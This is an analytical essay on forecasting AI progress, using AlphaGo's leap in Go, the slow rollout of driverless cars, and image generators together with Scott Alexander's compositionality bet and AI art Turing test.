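DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its first match against a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015 and won 5–0. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer who co-founded MIRI, responded that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took it as evidence that new algorithms can cause sudden jumps in ability, and as a sign that AI researchers might be getting close to something fundamental about how human intelligence works.

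Brundage thought AlphaGo was less surprising than it looked. It had a larger team and far more hardware than the programs that set the earlier trend. He argued that one should adjust for hardware, training data and effort before calling AlphaGo a leap in algorithms. On one GPU it would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. He guessed that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but thought it unclear whether it had departed from a properly adjusted one.

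The game records support Brundage on the number of years. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi four stones each and won 77%, 86% and 99% of its games, so it was more than 3.5 stones stronger than any of them. The professional matches give a similar figure, since programs went from about 5.5 on the amateur scale in March 2015 to at least 9 a year later. A jump of 3.5 stones equals three and a half years of earlier progress at one stone a year, a little over four at the 0.8 stones a year since 2008, and more than eight at the 0.4 stones a year of the slow decade before 2008. These are minimums, because AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 and was probably somewhat stronger than him.

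The figure of a decade seems to have come from some experts' expectations. People at DeepMind and elsewhere had been saying that experts thought such a win was ten or more years away. Coulom thought so, but Yamashita and Bowling did not, and Brundage knew of no careful survey. The only trend that could justify the figure is one that starts in 2012, when progress stopped, and that trend never reaches the champion's level.

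Yudkowsky has a better case on the cause of the jump, because hardware alone had not produced one before. In 2008, MoGo needed a nine-stone handicap to beat a professional, even though it ran on a supercomputer with 3,200 cores. AlphaGo had fewer CPUs, though they were newer and it also had GPUs. The following month, MoGo played the same professional on 800 cores with a seven-stone handicap and lost twice.

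A rough calculation suggests the same for the programs of 2015. Crazy Stone used slightly fewer than 48 CPUs and was a little weaker than the smallest AlphaGo, so 2,200 is a generous estimate of its rating. Forty times as many processors is 5.3 doublings. At 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would gain 530 points and reach about 2,730, some 300 points below the large AlphaGo. The true gain would probably be lower, because the benefit shrinks with each doubling and Go programs use processors less efficiently when they are spread across many machines.

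Results after the match also count against the view that AlphaGo's strength came mostly from hardware. Zen's developers adopted neural networks, and late in 2016 Zen played three even games against Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional. It lost 2–1, but it was running on one server with 44 cores and four GPUs. In March 2017 it lost narrowly to Mi Yuting, one of the world's best players. Morawiecki (2017), in *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, reported that Zen still estimated its chance of winning at 84% when it was already two or three points behind. Its programmer Hideki Kato explained that the developers had trained its value network under slightly different scoring rules. That July Zen beat another 9-dan professional, Chou Chun-Hsun, in both of their games without a handicap.

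Zen went from needing a four-stone handicap to winning even games in about five years, with nearly all of the gain in the last eighteen months. That late gain required the new method and a modest amount of hardware. But Zen's developers could read DeepMind's paper, and by then the media company Dwango was supporting them. DeepMind had needed a large team to find out what worked, and others could then copy it with less effort. Brundage's adjustment for effort therefore holds up better than his adjustment for hardware.

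Credit is also hard to divide between hardware and methods, because the value of the hardware depended on the method. GPUs were of little use to a program without neural networks, just as faster processors had been of little use before UCT.

The new method did not help everywhere. *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) gives a rating of 2,412 for Giraffe, a chess program that Matthew Lai built around a neural network in 2015, which was about the level of chess programs in the late 1990s. Lai had far fewer resources than DeepMind, and chess programmers already had good ways to judge a position, so there was less to gain from learning to judge one.

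### What a forecaster would have needed to know

A yearly gain in playing strength combines two things that a graph of results does not separate:

gain per year = (points per doubling of computing power × doublings per year) + points from better methods

Grace estimated that better hardware and better methods contributed about equally to the improvement of older Go programs. As long as programmers bought slightly better computers each year and kept refining the same methods, both contributions stayed fairly steady and a straight-line forecast worked. DeepMind changed both at once. If processors double in power every two years, a forty-fold increase takes almost eleven years, but DeepMind got it by using forty times as many processors.

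To predict the jump, a forecaster in early 2015 would have had to know that a rich company would make Go a priority, roughly how much hardware it would use, and that neural networks would learn to judge positions well enough to benefit from that hardware. Some of this could have been guessed. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, the move-predicting networks were public, and Brundage reports that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before the match generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone similar could speed up progress. But none of this showed when the jump would come, and nobody outside the company could have known how well the value network would work.

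DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui almost four months after the match. In November 2015, between the match and the announcement, the public record still showed DolBaram losing two games out of three to a 7-dan professional, with a handicap of four to six stones in its favor. Anyone who updated the Go trend at the end of that year, however carefully, lacked its most important data point.

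Someone who decides how much weight to give hardware, data and staff after seeing the result can make almost any jump look expected. Brundage proposed publishing forecasts in advance for different levels of resources, and he tried a simple version the day before the Lee match. He extended the relationship between GPUs and rating from two seconds per move to about five minutes, which gave AlphaGo a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had also been improving the program since October, so the result doesn't show that the extra thinking time alone was enough to win.

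Budgets grew outside Go as well. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, cites an OpenAI estimate that the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold in the six years from the image-recognition network AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. The price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for a factor of between 3 and 32, and most of the rest had to come from spending, which rose by a factor of roughly 10,000 or more. A forecaster who extrapolates from results in those years also assumes that budgets will keep growing at a similar pace.

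At the start of 2017, Brundage extended a graph of scores on several dozen Atari video games by eye. He gave 80% odds that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% by the end of the year. On this scale, random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, so he marked the forecast as true in Brundage (2018), *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. But Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems, and the best score he knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%. Marc Bellemare, the Atari expert who helped him check the results, told him that comparing Ape-X with earlier systems was more a way of "measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers".

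## Driving, where a demonstration was far from a service

A chess or Go program that wins a match has reached the milestone, but a car can complete an impressive journey and still be many years away from carrying passengers without a driver. The first long demonstration came 25 years before the first public service.

In 1995 a car built by German engineer Ernst Dickmanns's team drove from Munich to Denmark and back, steering by camera. Schmidhuber gives the distance as 1,000 miles and the top speed as 120 mph, in normal traffic, and the car overtook other vehicles by itself. A safety driver took over only rarely, in critical situations. The trip showed that a car could handle most of a long motorway journey under supervision. Whether it could do without the safety driver depends on how often critical situations arise, and a single trip gives little information about that.

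DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered about seven miles of a desert course of roughly 140. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. The desert had no pedestrians, junctions or oncoming traffic, so extrapolating from that eighteenfold gain in 19 months would have predicted driverless cars far too soon. The November 2007 race took place on the streets of a disused air base, where six vehicles completed about 60 miles among other cars. Second Thoughts dates the commercial competition to build self-driving cars from that event, and judges that the cars were still not ready for general use 16 years later.

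In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in a small Google car with a top speed of 25 mph. Waymo calls this the first ride in a self-driving car on public roads, which makes sense only if rides with a safety driver don't count. From the summer of 2019 the company drove a few hundred customers around the Phoenix suburbs without a safety driver, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). These customers had signed agreements not to discuss their rides, so outsiders had little to check. Driverless trips made up only 5–10% of Waymo's rides in 2020 until the service opened to the public that October. The fleet was still small, and Waymo passed its first million miles without a driver only in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023).

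### Promises with dates

From about 2016, carmakers and technology companies announced when driverless cars would arrive. Six of their forecasts show the range:

| Made | Company | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a high-volume commercial ride service | 2021 | Did not happen |
| October 2016 | Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Did not happen |
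| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Did not happen; GM disbanded its taxi company, Cruise, in 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production | About 2022 | 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
| October 2025 | Tesla | 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Tesla cut the target to about 60 in November |
| 2025 | Waymo | Service in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | End of 2026 | All five open by September 2026 |

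The figures for Jaguars and Austin come from the roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). Tesla's cars in Austin carried an employee in the front passenger seat, so even 500 of them would not have been a driverless service. Tesla had also planned to expand to six more cities by the end of 2025 but opened in none.

Brooks also keeps a list of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. He picked the forecasts to illustrate hype, so they probably aren't a fair sample, but if executives' forecasts were generally good, he would have had to select very heavily to get none right out of eighteen.

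The forecast that succeeded differed from the others because Waymo was announcing its own plan, one year ahead, for a service that already worked and in cities it chose itself. Tesla's failed forecasts show that predicting only a short time ahead is not enough without a working service.

A forecaster could instead have projected the number of rides. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo's weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and concluded that they could reach a million by early 2026. The arithmetic is right, since rides growing at that rate quadruple in about ten months. But in 2026 Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, so within a year the projection was about double the actual figure. A company can grow 25-fold from a tiny base by adding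 several hundred cars, but the next fourfold increase takes thousands, along with depots and permits.

### A sceptic's record

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and scores them every New Year. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He now considers them slightly too optimistic overall, although readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic.

His least successful driving prediction was that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", about eight years ahead of his date. He did not mark the prediction wrong, because people in a control centre help the cars when they get stuck.

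Brooks's reasoning depends on the engineers' scale of automation. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over but may be limited to certain areas and weather. A level 5 car has no such limits. Brooks argues that everyone had level 4 in mind in 2018, and that a car with remote helpers falls somewhat short of it. One commenter in calvinfo's forum thread, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, called this "rules lawyering" because people step in so seldom.

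Brooks applies the same strict definition to the executives' promises, but his 2018 wording did not mention remote help, and most readers would have taken "driverless" to mean that nobody was driving. On that reading, he was wrong by most of a decade. He may also have been wrong to predict that no major US city would have a more restricted driverless taxi service before 2021, since Waymo opened to the public in the Phoenix suburbs 12 weeks before that year began.

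He did better on how fast such services would spread. He said they would not reach ten major cities before 2025, and Waymo ended 2025 with five. He also said they would not reach 50 of the 100 largest before 2028. Waymo was in 15 cities in November 2026, so it would have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 for this forecast to fail.

A "no earlier than" forecast is easier to get right than a promise, however, because it is correct even if the event never happens. Nearly everything in the field was late, so anyone who set such limits would have scored well. Brooks deserves more credit because he set them when executives were promising earlier dates.

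### Why early progress misled

Engineers of self-driving cars discover new problems as they solve earlier ones. Second Thoughts points out that they can't learn how a car copes with rubbish blowing across the road until it can stay in its lane, and that it won't travel far enough to meet many fire engines until it can cope with the rubbish. Nobody seems to have predicted that pranksters would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete.

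The arithmetic of failure makes this worse. A car's total failure rate is a sum over situations:

failures per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

where f is how often a situation arises per mile and p is the chance that the car mishandles it. Suppose that one common situation arises every ten miles and the car gets it wrong one time in ten. There are also 1,000 rare situations that the car always gets wrong, each arising once in ten million miles. The car fails about once every 99 miles, and the rare situations cause only 1% of the failures.

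Engineers then make the car a thousand times better at the common situation. It now fails once every 9,100 miles, a 92-fold improvement, and the rare situations cause 91% of the failures. Another tenfold gain would require fixing 990 of the 1,000 rare situations, and a fleet meets each one only about once every ten million miles. In practice, one software change may fix hundreds of situations together, so the work need not grow this steeply. But there is no reason to expect the second tenfold gain to take less work than the first, although someone who extrapolates from the early improvement will expect that.

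A demonstration is too short to expose rare failures. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles has an 88% chance of finishing a 132-mile course. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, puts the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. If every failure caused a crash, the car would need to become about 500 times more reliable to match people, which is nearly three tenfold gains. Matching the human death rate, one per 92 million miles, could take five. If each tenfold gain took three years, the car would match people on crashes in about eight years and on deaths in about fifteen. A chart of the percentage of miles driven without a failure would barely show these gains, because the figure would already be 99.9% after the first demonstration.

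Rare events can also affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests human confirmation. According to the company statement that Brooks quotes, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. The system had handled smaller outages. A per-mile average would hardly have shown the problem beforehand, because it arises only when hundreds of cars need help in the same hour.

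### Disengagements as a score

The obvious measure to extrapolate was miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement is when the system fails or the test driver has to take over, and California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each one. The figures are public and yearly, like chess ratings, but they don't measure performance on a fixed task.

A company's average miles per disengagement depends partly on where it chooses to test. A car might need a takeover every 50,000 miles in quiet suburbs and every 5,000 miles downtown. If it drives a tenth of its miles downtown, it averages about 26,000 miles per disengagement. If it drives half of them there, the average falls to about 9,000, although the car is no worse and its engineers are probably learning more. Companies also differ in how readily their test drivers take over, and telling drivers to be cautious lowers the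 figure.

In calvinfo's thread, a commenter gives the 2024 figures as about 10,000 miles for Waymo and 28,000 for Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. By this measure Zoox was far ahead. In service it was a distant second, offering free rides in small parts of two cities. (The figures are second-hand, but the ranking is the point.)

The counts also leave out the advice that remote staff give to driverless cars. Brooks reports a belief that Waymo's cars receive such advice every few miles, which is compatible with one disengagement per 10,000 miles. Finally, forecasters have no target comparable to the chess champion's rating. Nobody knows how many miles per disengagement would make it safe to remove the driver, because some takeovers prevent a death and others only a delay.

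### How many miles would prove it

Crashes are a better measure, but the worst ones are so rare that evidence accumulates very slowly. Kalra and Paddock calculated how slowly. Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through the mile without one. The chance of n miles in a row without a death is Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, a fleet must drive far enough that a car with that rate would probably have killed someone by then:

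C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 0.0000000109. With C at 95%, ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(R) is almost exactly −F, so n comes to 275 million miles. More generally, a perfect record over n miles rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate above 3/n. By this rule, the record of the 2005 desert race winner rules out only failure rates above about one every 44 miles.

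A perfect record is the best case. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, or showing that it is 20% lower than the human rate, takes far longer:

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if similar to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
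| Rate 20% lower than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. It would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles in their first figure on deaths, and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion in their last. They concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving before release. That conclusion holds, but Waymo avoided the problem by collecting the miles in service. Its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week when it published its results for 170 million miles. At that pace, 275 million miles takes 16 months, but 11 billion still takes more than 50 years.

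By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. This does not settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. The calculation assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's headline table does not separate deaths from serious injuries. The human rate covers every kind of road, including freeways, where Waymo has done little of its driving. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so the early miles are evidence about older versions of the system.

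Injuries are common enough for a firmer comparison. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, or 82% fewer. The human figure includes an estimate of the crashes people don't report, about a third of the total. Without that estimate, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

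These are Waymo's own figures, though it publishes the data and Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had. In Austin the rate was higher than for human drivers, but Waymo did not open there until 2025, so the sample was probably small.

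### Late 2026

If the milestone is a driverless car that the public can hail in part of a city, Waymo had reached it in 15 US cities by November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The service areas vary greatly in size. Waymo had more than 1,200 cars covering 860 square kilometres in the San Francisco area, but only about 100 cars covering 130 square kilometres in Dallas, according to Bloomberg estimates cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). In Los Angeles the service covered more than 210 square miles (about 540 square kilometres) but did not go to the international airport.

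The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin in November and that the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation the next day. In January, Brooks had called Tesla's planned taxi without a steering wheel "years away from any realistic deployment". Whether the launch proves him wrong depends on how many more cars Tesla deploys.

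The stricter milestone of a service that needs no human judgement had still not been reached. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote worker had wrongly confirmed that no children were present. Waymo had told regulators that in November 2025 it finished updating its software to stop its cars from passing school buses. Most of the known violations came after that date, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, although Waymo said that it had received no citations since March.

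Waymo's service included freeways for about a year. It had expanded onto them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. The company withdrew from freeways in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. After it returned to freeways, three cars drove into another closed construction area in early November, and the next day a Waymo car tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

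Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed two more recalls. It was still working on the remedy for closed lanes when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* appeared. Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents. Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't apply to them, because its human crash rates exclude freeways. A forecaster who in 2025 counted freeway driving as achieved would have had to reverse that judgment twice in 2026.

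The broadest milestone is a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that no company claimed to have reached it. That May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. Driving in snow was largely untested. Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snowfall at the start of the year, and its Denver service, which opened in September with a few dozen cars, had not yet gone through a winter.

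## Generative art, where there was no agreed scale

Self-driving companies could at least count crashes. A forecaster in 2015 predicting when programs would make art could find scores for the quality of generated pictures, but nobody knew what score would count as "art" or "indistinguishable from human work".

### Measuring pictures

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which became the standard score. An object-recognition network converts each image into a list of numbers, and FID measures how far the real and generated sets differ in the average and spread of those numbers. A score of zero means that the average and spread match, and higher scores are worse.

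FID rose steadily when Heusel and colleagues added blur, noise or black rectangles to pictures, so it detects crude faults well. But it only measures resemblance to a chosen set of images, so a program that copied those images exactly would get a perfect score of zero, and a painter with a new style would score poorly.

FID can also disagree with people's preferences. *SDXL* (2023) describes a version of Stable Diffusion whose output people clearly preferred to that of two earlier versions, although its FID was the worst of the three. A forecaster who measured progress by FID would have recorded a decline.

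Later tests check whether a picture matches its prompt, the description the user typed. One of them, GenEval, uses software to check details such as the number, colour and position of objects. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scores 0.89 out of 1, according to *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), whose developers no longer use GenEval as a main test because its scores differ so much from human preferences. *EPIC* (2026) calls the test "substantially saturated". When another AI model, GPT-5.5, rechecked 227 of EPIC's pictures that GenEval had marked as failures, it classified 190 as satisfying the prompt. GPT-5.5 also makes mistakes, but if it was even roughly right, most of the gap between EPIC's score and a perfect one came from marking errors. A curve fitted to such scores would flatten mostly because of flaws in the test.

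### From 2014 to 2026

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can't tell the difference, so nobody has to write down what a good picture looks like.

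In 2015, a network drew small, blurry pictures from captions, but they attracted little public attention. OpenAI's first DALL·E followed in 2021 and DALL·E 2 in April 2022. In *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, Roose (2022) explained that DALL·E 2 uses diffusion, which starts from random pixels and refines them repeatedly until they match the description. DALL·E 2's pictures were four times as detailed as those of the first version.

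Competitors followed within months. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* lists Google's Imagen in May, Google's Parti in June, Midjourney in July and Stable Diffusion in August. That summer, a picture Jason Allen made with Midjourney won first prize in a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair. A forecaster who extrapolates from the time between milestones has to decide whether to count these events as one milestone or several.

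Progress continued after the tools became public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in August 2025 and Nano Banana Pro that November, according to *GenArena* (2026), and *GenOlympiad* (2026) dates OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2.5 to 2026. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests whether programs can build a new picture from several reference pictures, GPT-Image-2 scored 96 for quality but only 82 for consistency. An AI judge gave both scores, though a judge from a different company picked the same top three models.

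Music and video followed. An AI-generated song imitating the singers Drake and The Weeknd went viral in 2023. By 2025 Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could make short videos with matching sound, and Suno could produce a song with vocals from a short description.

### What people expected

The best-known forecast about creative work came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They estimated the chance that computers could take over each of 702 occupations and treated "creative intelligence" as one of three barriers to automation.

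| Occupation | Estimated chance of automation |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 1.5% |
| Photographers | 2.1% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Fine artists, including painters, sculptors and illustrators | 4.2% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 89% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Frey and Osborne, together with a group of machine-learning researchers, first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They labelled taxi drivers as automatable, for example, and fashion designers as not. A statistical model then extended the labels to the rest, using nine measures of what each job requires, including originality and knowledge of the fine arts. Fine artists were not among the 70, so their 4.2% came from a model that had learned from the group's own judgements. The number therefore adds very little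 support for the belief that creative jobs were safe.

Frey and Osborne held that belief because they thought that computers could produce novelty easily enough, and that the main obstacle was "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly" to put them in a program. Go programmers had been stuck for much the same reason, and in both cases networks that learned from examples made a formula unnecessary. The GAN paper came out the year after the forecast. Frey and Osborne had also written that computers could already do almost any task outside the three barriers, given enough data for pattern recognition, but they did not expect this to apply to pictures.

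Two years later, *Creativity vs robots*, a report from the British charity Nesta, also found that creative jobs would resist automation much better than most. According to Fortune (2015), the report found that 86% of highly creative workers in the United States faced low or no risk.

Picture generators don't strictly refute any of this. Frey and Osborne labelled an occupation automatable only if machines could do all of its tasks, and an illustrator also has to discuss a commission with the client and revise the work. In their 2023 reappraisal, they asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, they still considered creative jobs less prone to automation but warned of more competition and lower wages. The forecast about jobs may yet prove right, but it was a poor guide to when a program would be able to make the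 pictures.

### Ranking abilities by human difficulty

It seems natural to assume that machines will learn skills in order of how difficult people find them. Most adults can drive and few can paint well, so driving should come first and art near the end.

By the usual landmark dates, driving came first, in October 2020, and art followed in August 2022. The gap was under two years, although an 89% chance of automation for taxi drivers and a 4% chance for artists had suggested something closer to decades. Picture generators also spread much faster. Anyone with a suitable computer could run Stable Diffusion as soon as it came out, whereas Waymo's taxis still covered only parts of 15 cities six years after they opened to the public. If the driving milestone is instead a car that can go anywhere a person could drive, art came first.

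Moravec's paradox, his point about checkers and one-year-olds, gives a better forecast for driving, but is ambiguous for art. Painting is a specialised adult skill, like checkers, which suggests an early date, but it also depends on knowing what things look like, which Moravec considered hard for machines, so the date could be late. For still pictures, the ImageNet result of 2015 had already weakened the case for a late date.

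The paradox should be applied carefully even to driving. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne endorsed it and wrote that self-driving vehicles had so far worked only in fairly structured places such as harbours, mines and warehouses. By then Waymo had been carrying the public around the Phoenix suburbs for more than two years.

The amount of available data and how serious mistakes are might have been better guides. The internet already held vast numbers of captioned pictures. Someone who asks for ten pictures can throw away nine bad ones, but a self-driving taxi has to get nearly every trip right. Both facts were available in 2013, though they are much easier to pick out in hindsight.

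### A bet on five pictures

Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed in 2022 that DALL·E 2 drew the right objects but mixed up how they fitted together. If he asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, the lipstick could end up on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality. Alexander guessed that a few more months of research would solve most such problems. A commenter named Vitor thought a true solution was "AI-complete", meaning it would take something like general intelligence.

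They bet $100 that June. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. A model would make ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, three of the five prompts each had at least one picture that was right in every detail. If the two disagreed, a writer known as Gwern would decide.

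| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won his bet in three months. Google had unveiled Imagen in May, so he thought a model could probably have met the terms before he made the bet. Because Imagen would not generate people, he had used robots instead. Readers objected that several details were wrong.

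Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had ten evaluators judge each picture. Only the prompt about a cat in a top hat clearly passed, with up to nine votes out of ten. The evaluators split five to five on the best llama picture, partly over whether a round object near the tail was a bell. Nobody thought the robot in the last scene looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs that should have been red looked orange. Surge also had 20 people compare pictures from Imagen and DALL·E 2 without knowing which model had made them. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL·E 2 on two. Alexander, who had scored the models 3–0, withdrew his claim and waited.

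Forecasters expected Scott Alexander to win his bet soon. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people gave a combined 90% chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, by the end of 2023. Prediction market users put the chance at 62%. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, ruled that neither model had met the bet's terms. The forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get, which may explain some of their overconfidence.

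The bet did produce a rough scale, from 0 to 5, so a forecaster in January 2024 could have tried a hindcast-style projection. A straight line through the scores of 0, 1 and 2, using Surge's verdict for September 2022, reaches 3 in November 2024. Alexander gave Imagen 3 a score of 3 the next month. This match is weak evidence that the method works, because the 90% prediction interval for that November runs from about minus 3 to plus 9, which covers the whole scale.

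On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five prompts right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won the bet, although he counted the basketball as red only after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. Alexander's original guess of a few months was still wrong by any standard except his own early scoring. Although the criterion was in writing from the start, judgements of when it was met differed by almost three years.

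Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, accepted the result in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them, deliberately or not. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, among them a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

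His new prompt was also harder, so we can't tell whether novelty or difficulty caused the failure. GPT-4o correctly drew another of his examples, a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee, which is evidence against pure memorisation. But Marcus is right that getting three prompts out of five is a weak test of a general ability, and Alexander found a crowded scene about a fox that GPT-4o could not get right.

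### Telling AI pictures from human ones

Alexander also tested whether people could recognise AI pictures. In 2024, about 11,000 of his readers labelled 50 pictures as human or AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test*. The pictures ranged from Renaissance paintings to digital art, with nearly equal numbers made by people and by AI.

The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who guessed on all 50 pictures would do at least that well about one time in ten, so a typical reader's score was very weak evidence of skill. Professional artists scored 66%, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%. Five people got 49 out of 50, which is practically impossible by luck.

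Alexander said he left out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, avoided DALL·E's recognisable house style, and excluded human works with obvious giveaways. He was therefore testing people on selected examples of the best AI output, and they would probably do better on ordinary AI pictures. The participants were his readers, who are not a random sample of the public. *AI Art Turing Test*, a later website built on his data, notes that he did not count skipped pictures, so readers could raise their scores by skipping the ones they were unsure about.

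Many readers assumed that pictures in 19th-century styles were by humans and that digital pictures were by AI. 60% thought a painting by Ingres was AI-made, perhaps because the Greek lettering on its temple looks like gibberish when read as English. Readers' two favourite pictures were both AI-generated. Most of the popular AI pictures were Impressionist, but AI still had four of the top ten when all the Impressionist pictures were removed.

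On average, 40% of readers took an AI picture for human work. Alexander compared this with Alan Turing's suggestion that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. AI passed by that standard, but on the same data it would have failed if the standard had been that artists can do no better than guess.

### Is imitation the achievement?

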